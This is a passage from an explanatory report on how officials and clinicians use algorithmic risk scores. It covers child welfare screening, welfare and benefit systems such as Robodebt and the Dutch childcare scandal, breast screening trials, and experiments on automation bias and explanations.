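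Without the tool, teams investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. The tool seemed to reduce investigations of Black children, especially those with low scores, and the researchers found no sign that this put them in more danger. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, so one or two large families could shift the figures.

Grimon and Mills conclude that staff and the algorithm together also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The law barred them from testing an algorithm that decided by itself, so they estimated its results, assuming it would select the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation. For children whom staff investigated but the algorithm would not have selected, the researchers assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. For children whom the algorithm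 would have selected but staff did not investigate, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped.

Under realistic assumptions, the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The trial is therefore good evidence of augmentation but only suggestive evidence of complementarity. Letting the algorithm decide alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did. However, the designers deliberately kept the new allegation out of the model, and an algorithm given the caller's words might be much harder for a team to beat.

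### Scores that staff explained away

Staff in another Colorado county found less use for a similar tool. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of Douglas County team meetings covering 207 reports. Some of the teams could see a score, also from 1 to 20. They found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an unclear allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered whether a child's cuts could really be scratches.

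Teams never questioned a score that matched their own judgment. They dismissed scores in the middle of the scale as uninformative. When a score contradicted their judgment, they looked for reasons the tool might be wrong. One caseworker said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

Some of these reasons were good, since the tool's data could not show that a mother had just injured her child or that a family already had a social worker. Others were guesses. For instance, staff assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but this tool did not use criminal records. A caseworker who dismisses a score because of a mistaken belief about what goes into it is as likely to discard a useful warning as a false one. Accepting scores only when they match one's own judgment is also close to selective adherence, though the transcripts don't show whether stereotypes played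 any part.

The timing of the score may explain part of the difference between the two counties. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams heard the score before they deliberated. In Douglas County, staff had to reach an initial judgement before seeing the score, which protected their independence but gave them a position to defend. Nobody has tested this explanation. The transcripts also came from the tool's first months, and they can't show whether the children whom staff chose not to investigate came to harm.

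### When the clerk's power existed on paper

American hotline workers could consult the records, hear the allegation and reject the score. Clerks in Polish job centres had a similar right to disagree with their system but rarely used it. According to the digital rights report GISWatch, the centres sorted unemployed people between 2014 and 2019 with an automated system, using demographic data and a computer-based interview. The clerk asked the questions and entered the answers, each of which scored from 0 to 8. The total put the person in one of three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for.

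HIIG, a Berlin research institute on the internet and society, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile had little chance of getting ordinary help such as training, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed there. The interview took few individual circumstances into account. Its question about the main obstacle to finding work seemed open-ended but had 22 fixed answers.

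Clerks could see the profile and change it, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100. As with VioGén, this low override rate does not prove that they trusted the system. The government's own evaluation suggests that they did not, since 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% thought it should change, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The override rate can also miss some disagreement, because a clerk who disliked the likely result could have picked a different answer from the list.

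The government had little reason to encourage overrides. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how policymakers promoted the tool as "objective" in contrast with the "subjective" judgement of front-line officials. A clerk who changed a profile was reintroducing that subjective judgement. Profiling eventually ended because of a legal challenge, not because of clerks' overrides. Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, arguing that parliament should have set out in law which data the system could use. The court agreed in 2018, and the government abandoned profiling the following year.

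### When the reviewer could not see the reason

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications an official should check by hand. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. In 2021 Amnesty International reported that officials were given no information about why the model had flagged an application.

The Dutch reviewers could read the parent's file, ask for documents and, in principle, clear the parent, but they could not correct the model's error because they did not know what it was. They saw only that the system had flagged the parent, and might reasonably have assumed that the flag was justified. If they had known that nationality was raising the scores, some might have objected. An Allegheny screener who thinks a score is too high, by contrast, can look up the record behind it and decide that an old case no longer matters.

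The model was only one cause of the scandal. Officials also demanded a whole year's benefit back over small mistakes, such as a missing signature, and for years the courts allowed it. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell into severe debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Officials and judges made the algorithm's mistakes worse, because the consequences of being flagged were so harsh.

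### When nobody checked

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not use machine learning, began in 2015. The government compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with annual income records from the tax office. Where the two differed and the person did not explain why, a program divided the annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

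Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a fortnight for the first half of the year, $16,900 in all, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits. Averaging spreads her earnings over the whole year, as if she had earned $650 every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, the program calculates that she was overpaid $250 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. It bills her $3,250, although she owes nothing.

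A clerk with her payslips would have found the mistake in minutes. Before Robodebt, officers examined such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for the details. The scheme removed that step from most cases and left the people who received its letters to find payslips that might be several years old. Staff had no chance to reject a debt before it was raised.

The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The case shows the value of even a routine human check when an algorithm's error is obvious to anyone who sees the documents. It also shows the limits of comparing average accuracy, since the program was right about people with steady earnings but wrong about those with irregular work, who are more likely to need benefits.

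### The UK's benefit models

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag possible fraud among people who ask for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department defends the system by saying that a member of staff always makes the final decision about payment. In late 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain the department's own fairness analysis, which showed statistically significant differences in how the model treated people by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

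The department judged that these differences raised no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because staff review the flagged cases. The analysis did not cover race, sex or religion. The evidence from Allegheny makes it reasonable to hope that staff will correct some errors, but staff there had the family's records, a caller's account and experience from before the tool. Staff may pay an honest claimant in the end, but only after the model has chosen who has to wait and answer questions, and reviewing flagged claims can't find fraud that the model failed to flag. To find out whether its staff correct the differences, the department would have to publish how often they clear flagged people in each group and compare this with a random sample of claims.

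### Amsterdam's abandoned model

Amsterdam spent years building Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and compared it with caseworkers' own judgement before relying on it. An investigator would still have examined each flagged application and could have cleared it. The designers left nationality and gender out of the model, and consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the project.

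An early version still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others, so the designers adjusted the weight of cases in the training data. They then ran the model on real applications in 2023, alongside the existing process. A 2025 joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported that the bias had returned, but the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that deserved scrutiny.

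The city ended the project in November 2023 and left the choice with its caseworkers. Their judgement may also be biased, and ending the project did not correct that. But the trial had measured both the model and the staff on the same kind of application, and the model's results did not justify using it.

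## Do clinicians decide better with algorithms?

Clinicians do decide better with algorithms in breast cancer screening. In large studies in Sweden and Germany, radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, found more cancers with an algorithm's help and sent few or no extra healthy women for tests. Algorithms have helped less elsewhere. Radiologists reading chest X-rays were no more accurate on average with a program that was more accurate than most of them, and doctors who could consult a language model on written cases scored far below the model itself.

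### Two radiologists for every scan

Breast screening programmes look for cancer in women who have no symptoms. In Germany, radiologists find it in about six of every 1,000 women screened. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In Germany, if either radiologist thinks a scan is suspicious, the two discuss it with a senior colleague. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, which may include a biopsy, the examination of a tissue sample.

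Double reading takes up a lot of radiologists' time, and many countries are short of them. It also misses some cancers. By some estimates, 20% to 30% of interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next, were visible on the previous scan. An algorithm could therefore help by doing some of the reading or by pointing out what radiologists overlook.

### The Swedish trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MASAI trial used an algorithm to assign scans to radiologists and to help them read those scans. The program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more.

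Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to read the scan before turning on the marks. The researchers wanted the score to influence them, because a radiologist who knows that cancer is very unlikely should raise fewer false alarms, and one who knows that it is fairly likely should look harder.

Of the 106,106 women who came for screening at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022, 172 declined to take part. A computer randomly assigned the rest to screening with the algorithm or to ordinary double reading. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read.

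| | Double reading | Radiologists with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| Recalled women who did not have cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

With the algorithm, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened, did 44% fewer readings and raised only seven more false alarms.

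The trial's main measure was interval cancers, because a program could find more cancers at screening and still miss more of the dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported that the rate was 12% lower with the algorithm, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. That met the trial's test, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%. It does not show that the algorithm prevents interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as an established reduction.

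In the table, radiologists with the algorithm found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone undetected for at least two years without the algorithm. Finding them early may spare some women harsher treatment later, but other extra cancers may be overdiagnosis, meaning they grow so slowly that they would never have done harm.

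The extra cancers found with the algorithm may have been early catches or cancers that would never have caused harm, and there is evidence for both. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. But 21 were subtypes with a poorer outlook, and radiologists using the algorithm found no more of the low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. If the extra cancers were early catches, the next screening round should find fewer cancers in the women screened with the algorithm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

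The results may also not apply more widely, because the researchers used one program and one make of scanner in a single country, and most of the radiologists were experienced. The researchers did not record the women's ethnicity.

MASAI compared a human-algorithm pair with two people, so it shows augmentation, but it can't show complementarity because it had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. The counts still suggest that the radiologists contributed a great deal. The program labelled 655 scans as extra high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39% of them. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have meant 3,800 recalls from those scores alone. Radiologists also recalled 169 women because of symptoms the women reported. The program had only the images, so it lacked this information,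 just as the town's model had no record of Daniel's stay in hospital.

### Germany's larger but less certain study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read every scan. The AI program tagged about 57% of scans as normal and gave no advice on those it could not classify confidently. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be clear, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

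After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. The adjustment was needed because the researchers did not assign scans at random. Radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the program's viewing software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the scans tagged normal there and switched back to their usual software for the harder ones, partly because it had better zoom tools. This left more of the suspicious scans in the comparison group.

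Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis and reweight the data so that the two groups matched on the program's tag and on which radiologists had read the scans. Before the adjustment, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with the program and 38.4 without it. After it, the figures were 37.4 and 38.3. The finding that the program did not increase recalls therefore depends on the adjustment. The result held up under several checks, but a randomised trial would not have needed the adjustment. Some of the study's authors worked for the company that makes the program.

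More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some never would have spread, so overdiagnosis is a bigger worry in PRAIM than in MASAI, where most of the extra cancers were invasive.

PRAIM's best contribution is its count of how often radiologists accepted the algorithm's alerts and how often they overruled its "normal" tags. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Radiologists also sent 8,032 scans for discussion despite a "normal" tag, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. More than one in three recalls that followed an accepted alert found a cancer, compared with about one in 95 when radiologists overruled a "normal" tag.

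The researchers then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read, recalls would have been 15% lower than in ordinary double reading, and the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers. It would have missed the 20 cancers among about 155,000 women with normal tags, but almost 1,900 healthy women would have avoided a recall. Leaving aside radiologists' time, a health service should therefore keep human readers for these scans only if it considers one missed cancer worse than about 95 needless recalls.

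### The British trial

Britain is now running a larger randomised trial, EDITH. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, the health service has started inviting women in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites, and expects nearly 700,000 to take part over three years.

*Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's entry in the public ISRCTN registry, describes three groups, assigned at random by clinic day. The first gets ordinary double reading. In the second, an algorithm replaces the second reader and looks for cancers that the first may have missed. In the third, an algorithm scores each scan, and one or two people then read it depending on the score, much as in MASAI. At least one person will look at every scan.

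The trial will test whether either use of the algorithm finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women without causing more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Each site will use one of several approved programs, and the researchers will compare results by ethnicity and income, which MASAI could not do. Recruitment should run until November 2028. Results on interval cancers will take about three years longer, because British women are screened only every three years.

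University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that the AI has proved as accurate as a human expert at finding cancer. But accuracy in tests doesn't always carry over to the clinic. O'Hare, writing for Imperial College London, describes a study of Google's screening program in the NHS. On stored scans from about 116,000 screenings, the program found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, and raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers ran it on 9,266 current cases in London, it recalled more women than the human readers did and exceeded the study's target. The researchers adjusted its criteria after two weeks, but it still recalled more women than the human readers.

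EDITH may also do less for staffing than ministers hope. According to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, the president of the Royal College of Radiologists said it "won't be a quick fix", since more than a fifth of breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030.

### Why an accurate program did not help

The screening studies compare whole ways of working, while *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a doctor sees an algorithm's estimate. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, sometimes with a program's estimate of how likely each medical condition was, the patient's clinical history, or both, and sometimes with neither. The program had learned from more than 220,000 X-rays but used only the image.

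Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. By that standard, the program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history helped a little, reducing their average error by 4%.

When the radiologists could see the program's estimates, their own moved 18% closer to them, but the gains and losses cancelled out on average. Seeing the program's estimate helped when the program was confident that a condition was absent. It did harm when the program was unsure, or when the radiologist, working alone, would have been confident that nothing was wrong.

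Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. The model uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A 20% chance, for example, is odds of 1 to 4.

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the program's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the program's evidence is how many times likelier its estimate would be if the patient had the condition than if they did not. A perfect reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both their own assessment and the program's evidence, counting only what the program adds to what they already know. The researchers estimated that radiologists gave their own assessment a weight of 0.88 and the program's evidence a weight of only 0.26.

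Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of fluid on a patient's lung, and the program's estimate is four times as likely if the fluid is there as if it isn't. If the program has noticed something new, the odds should rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a 50% chance. With b at 0.26, and ignoring the smaller error in d, the odds rise only by a factor of 4^0.26, or 1.43, so the radiologist is too cautious and ends at 26% instead of 50%.

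Now suppose the program has reacted to a faint shadow that the radiologist had already seen and allowed for. This adds no new information, so the right answer is still 20%, but the radiologist again moves to 26%. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists made both mistakes. They gave the program too little weight and treated its evidence as separate from their own, although both came from the same image. When the program put the chance of a condition between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, while a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

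Radiologists gave the program's estimates too little weight and also counted the same evidence twice. The first mistake alone could not have made their judgments worse, because each change of mind would have been in the right direction, but counting evidence twice can push a radiologist the wrong way. Urging doctors to trust a program more would therefore not stop the double counting.

### Dividing the cases

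The researchers then used their data to calculate whether each case should go to the program alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the program's estimate, given that estimate and the cost of a radiologist's time. In most cases one of the first two was best. A radiologist adds little for the extra time when the program's estimate is fairly certain, and does better without seeing the estimate when it is uncertain. Giving radiologists the estimate would be the best choice far more often if they combined the evidence correctly.

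The study calculated this division from an experiment with a 2019 academic program and did not test it in a hospital. It judged answers against the opinion of specialists, who can be wrong, though the results held under several other definitions of the right answer. Radiologists also differed, and 48% of them improved with the program's help.

The X-ray experiment may also help explain why results were better in breast screening. PRAIM's program gave advice only when its confidence was high, and its alerts appeared only after a radiologist had reached a different view. MASAI also divided the work, using the program's score to determine how many people read each scan. Neither study gave radiologists a page of middling probabilities, the kind of advice that did harm in the X-ray experiment. No trial has tested this explanation directly, and the tasks differ in other ways.

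### Language models and open-ended diagnosis

A mammography program answers one narrow question, but a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a description of a patient and suggest what is wrong. In a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. According to Sánchez's (2026) review of research on AI and diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

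These figures are dated, since GPT-4 is several generations old and doctors have had more time to learn what such models are good for. But the trial remains a clear example of a pair that fell far short of its stronger member. GPT-4 diagnosed better than the doctors, at least on these cases, yet they gained almost nothing from using it.

Written cases also suit a model unusually well because someone has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and written down the facts that matter. A doctor in a clinic has to find those facts, and a model's score on written cases doesn't measure how well it would find them.

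Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and follow a model's advice when it is wrong. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors did this even after training in how AI works. General training may not be enough to help a doctor spot a particular error. The review gives only a partial picture of this fast-moving field, because one person chose the studies and left out preprints, which are papers posted before a journal has accepted them.

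### Do doctors lose skill?

An algorithm could improve a doctor's decisions now but make the doctor a weaker partner over time. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and judge their performance by the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

Doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in a larger share of colonoscopies when a program highlights possible growths on the screen. Sánchez reports that this share rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial with 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another with 1,058. But a 2025 study found that when doctors worked without such a program, the share fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after using one had become part of their routine.

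The study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Once doctors had the program, they may also have chosen to work without it on different kinds of cases. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use the program for several months and then have everyone work without it. Sánchez describes the result as a signal from a single study, which does not establish how large or lasting the loss is.

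MASAI provides some indirect evidence that using the algorithm did not weaken radiologists' unaided reading. The same radiologists read scans with and without it, so if their unaided reading had worsened, the cancer detection rate in the double-reading group should have fallen during the trial. The rate was 5.1 per 1,000 women in the interim analysis and 5.0 in the final one. However, those radiologists kept reading many scans unaided, which they would not do after a full switch to the new system.

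Even if the colonoscopy result is right, patients may be better off while the program is running, because the gains in the trials were larger than the loss in doctors' own skill. That loss matters when the program fails or misses a growth that the doctor would once have seen. Public bodies face the same risk when they rely on a person to catch an algorithm's errors. New screeners in Allegheny County, for example, never learned to do the job without a score.

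### What courts and welfare offices lack

For some conditions, clinicians can later find out whether a decision was right. Radiologists learn from a biopsy within weeks whether a woman they recalled has cancer, and cancer registries later show which of the women they cleared fell ill. Courts learn nothing comparable about the people they detain. The biopsy result also doesn't depend on what the radiologist decided, whereas the Allegheny model predicted a child's removal from home, which is itself an official decision. Other medical conditions have no such check, which is why Agarwal and colleagues had to rely on specialists' opinions.

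Doctors and patients also mostly agree on the goal. In cancer screening, both want to catch dangerous cancers, though they may disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable. Judges in Virginia, by contrast, gave young defendants lighter sentences than their risk scores indicated, because they cared about blame as well as risk. If officials disagree about what a good decision is, a trial can't show that pairing them with an algorithm leads to more good decisions.

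Screening also has the advantages of large numbers and a second reader. MASAI enrolled more than 100,000 women in 20 months, enough to measure an outcome that affects fewer than two women in every 1,000. The programme used two radiologists to read scans, so the algorithm could save the second one's time, and doubtful cases went to a consensus meeting. A bail hearing usually has one judge and lasts a few minutes, so there is no second reader to replace and nobody to settle a disagreement between the judge and the algorithm's score.

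Finally, companies need approval to sell medical algorithms. The program in PRAIM was a certified medical device. Its maker trained radiologists before switching it on and had to monitor its performance in use. Regulators can also approve an algorithm to work alone. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, a program that looks for eye damage correctly identified 87.2% of those who had it and 90.7% of those who did not. The program met targets the US Food and Drug Administration had set in advance, and no specialist checked its answers. Courts and welfare agencies have mostly adopted risk scores without comparable approval.

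Medical rules and records can miss problems with algorithms. Sánchez also describes a program that hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested how well it ranked patients by risk, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hospital staff had not detected the problem in routine use.

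## Why do people misuse algorithmic advice, and what changes that?

People misuse algorithmic advice mainly because they can't tell when it is wrong, and because many offices make it safer to agree with a score than to question it. In experiments, people used scores better when they judged the case before seeing the score, while explanations of the score mostly did not help. Dividing cases between the person and the algorithm can in theory produce better decisions than either alone, but working out who should decide which cases requires data that few public bodies have.

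### Three kinds of misuse

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Officials can also follow advice mainly when it matches their beliefs or stereotypes, a pattern called selective adherence that worried the CDEI.

Counting mistakes is not enough to identify these kinds of misuse. Suppose an algorithm is right in 80 of 100 cases, an official alone is right in 70, and the official cannot tell which of the algorithm's answers are wrong. The official's best policy is to accept all 100 answers, including the 20 wrong ones. Someone who counted those 20 mistakes would wrongly conclude that the official had automation bias. Researchers therefore hold the advice fixed and vary something else, such as whether people think it came from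 a computer.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. They showed participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, which conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The researchers found no evidence that participants followed the prediction more often when they believed it came from an algorithm.

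In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert, with no significant difference between the two. When the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal, this selective adherence did not appear. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials may become less alert as the scandal fades from memory.

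Dutch police officers in *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, selectively trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Cressida Dick had argued that police officers may be unusually good at treating an algorithm's output sceptically, but these officers directed their scepticism at advice they disagreed with. That may protect the public from a bad algorithm, since officers will reject recommendations that look absurd, but it also means that a fair algorithm can do little to correct a biased officer.

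Studies of how people respond to algorithmic advice appear to conflict. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), participants who estimated a quantity from a picture or forecast a song's popularity gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

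The findings on trust in algorithms conflict less when their conditions are compared. Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for algorithms weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of another adviser's. Professional forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. An official using a risk score is usually a professional with their own view of the case who will eventually see the tool fail, and all three circumstances reduce trust.

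*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Here too, both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice, which the public did in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. That comparison depends partly on how often the advice was correct, because people can reject correct advice only when they receive it. Even so, the result suggests that people don't simply do what a computer tells them.

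### How people combine a score with their own view

Ben Green and Yiling Chen, computer scientists then both at Harvard, ran three experiments on how people use risk scores. In the earliest, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked 554 online workers to predict whether real defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Each worker read 25 short profiles and earned more money for better predictions. Some also saw a risk score about as accurate as those American courts use.

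People did better with the algorithm's score than without it, but worse than the algorithm alone. The false positive rate was 17.7% for people alone, 14.8% for people with the score and 10.1% for the algorithm. The more confident participants were, the less accurate they were, and their opinion of the algorithm's accuracy was unrelated to its actual accuracy on the defendants they saw.

Green and Chen then measured how much the score changed people's estimates. Suppose people who don't see the score estimate a defendant's risk at 30%, the score is 50%, and people who see it estimate 40%. The score's influence is 0.5, because it moved the estimate half of the way from 30% to 50%. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When the score was lower, its influence was about 0.6 for both. Participants were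 therefore more willing to let a score raise their estimate if the defendant was black.

They also went above the score more often for black defendants (30% of predictions) than for white defendants (22%). Race itself did not explain these departures once the researchers accounted for the defendants' records. Participants were reacting to previous arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which black defendants had more of on average, and were counting them a second time because the score already included them. Radiologists made the same mistake in Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray experiment, when they treated the program's evidence as separate from their own.

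A score can also change how much people care about risk, which is harder to notice than a wrong prediction. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 online workers. Half considered bail, and half considered government home-improvement loans meant to help people on low incomes. Within each half, some participants estimated risk and others made the decision, with or without a score. This let the researchers compare decisions about people who seemed equally risky.

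In the loans experiment, the score reduced participants' average estimate of the chance of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, and the new estimates were more accurate. In the researchers' simulation, rejections fell from 22.2% to 14.9% when the score changed only participants' predictions. But participants who saw the score actually rejected 23.2% of applicants, because it also made them more cautious about applicants they considered equally risky. When participants thought an applicant was 30% likely to default, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it.

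In the bail experiment, the score made participants more lenient towards people they thought low-risk and harsher towards those they thought high-risk. Detention fell for both races, but less for black defendants. The researchers estimated that the change in attitude to risk widened the racial gap in detention from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Participants didn't seem to notice this change, and those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

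The participants were online workers, and real loan officers, who have rules and budgets to follow, may behave differently. But the finding fits the earlier experiment in which a risk estimate made judges harsher on poorer defendants, and it points to a drawback that accuracy tests can't detect. A council could give its staff an excellent predictor of default and end up with a less generous loan scheme without anyone having decided on it.

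### What the workplace adds

People in experiments tend to reject good advice, yet Spanish police and Polish job centre clerks rarely changed what their systems calculated. Working conditions probably explain much of the difference.

The simplest reason people misuse algorithmic advice is lack of time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that people rely more on automated advice when tasks are complex or time is short. Suppose a clerk has 30 files to finish in a day, and checking a score takes ten minutes while accepting it takes one. Checking every score would take five hours, compared with half an hour to accept them all. A clerk who also has to answer the phone will accept most of the scores, whatever they think of the tool.

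The fear of blame that councils described to the CDEI also discourages overrides. A social worker who could be blamed for an override has reason to make one only when she is almost certain the algorithm is wrong, even if the public would be better off with far more overrides.

This seems to clash with *Computer Says No* (2021), which suggests that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and take in more information, which reduces automation bias. The difference is probably in what they are accountable for. Officials who may have to justify any decision, including a needless investigation, have a reason to look closely at every file, while those who have to justify only disagreeing with the algorithm have a reason to agree with it. Following a recommendation can also relieve a person of some of the responsibility, as it may have done for Kentucky's judges.

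Selective labels also skew the feedback officials get, because a judge may hear about a wrong release but never about a needless detention. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose faith in algorithms when they see them err. If that is right, judges will likely come to distrust recommendations to release far more than recommendations to detain, even if the recommendations to detain are wrong more often.

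Finally, officials often can't see what produced a score. Kentucky's judges saw a risk band, and Dutch tax officials saw only that the system had flagged a parent. Someone who doesn't know what a score includes can't tell whether a troubling fact is already in it. A judge who saw only "45" for Daniel might add points for his missed court date, which the model had already counted, or might not think to take the 12 points off after hearing about the hospital.

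### Explaining the score

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a flaw in early evidence that explaining an opaque score helps people use it. In the earlier studies they examined, the AI alone was more accurate than either the person alone or the two together. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have made them more accurate, whether or not they understood the explanation.

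They designed a fairer test by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the average participant, so that always agreeing with it would not raise average accuracy. Over 1,600 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that most influenced the answer.

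Human-AI pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone on all three tasks. But adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy rose when the AI was right, fell when it was wrong, and barely changed overall. Bansal and colleagues then tried also explaining the alternative answer whenever the AI's confidence was low, to prompt people to think twice. This did not significantly improve the results either.

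Later work mostly agrees. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference on average, and they had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust. One possible reason is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without checking its content. Checking takes effort, and people value advice mainly because it saves effort.

This is weaker evidence against explanations in public offices than it looks, because participants who judged beer reviews could check the highlighting only against the review, which the AI had also read. Daniel's judge, by contrast, could compare the model's listed reasons with what the lawyer said about the hospital. Staff in Allegheny County caught many of the faulty scores because they could open the records behind them, which may be more useful to an experienced official than a computer's summary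 of its own reasoning.

### Making people judge first

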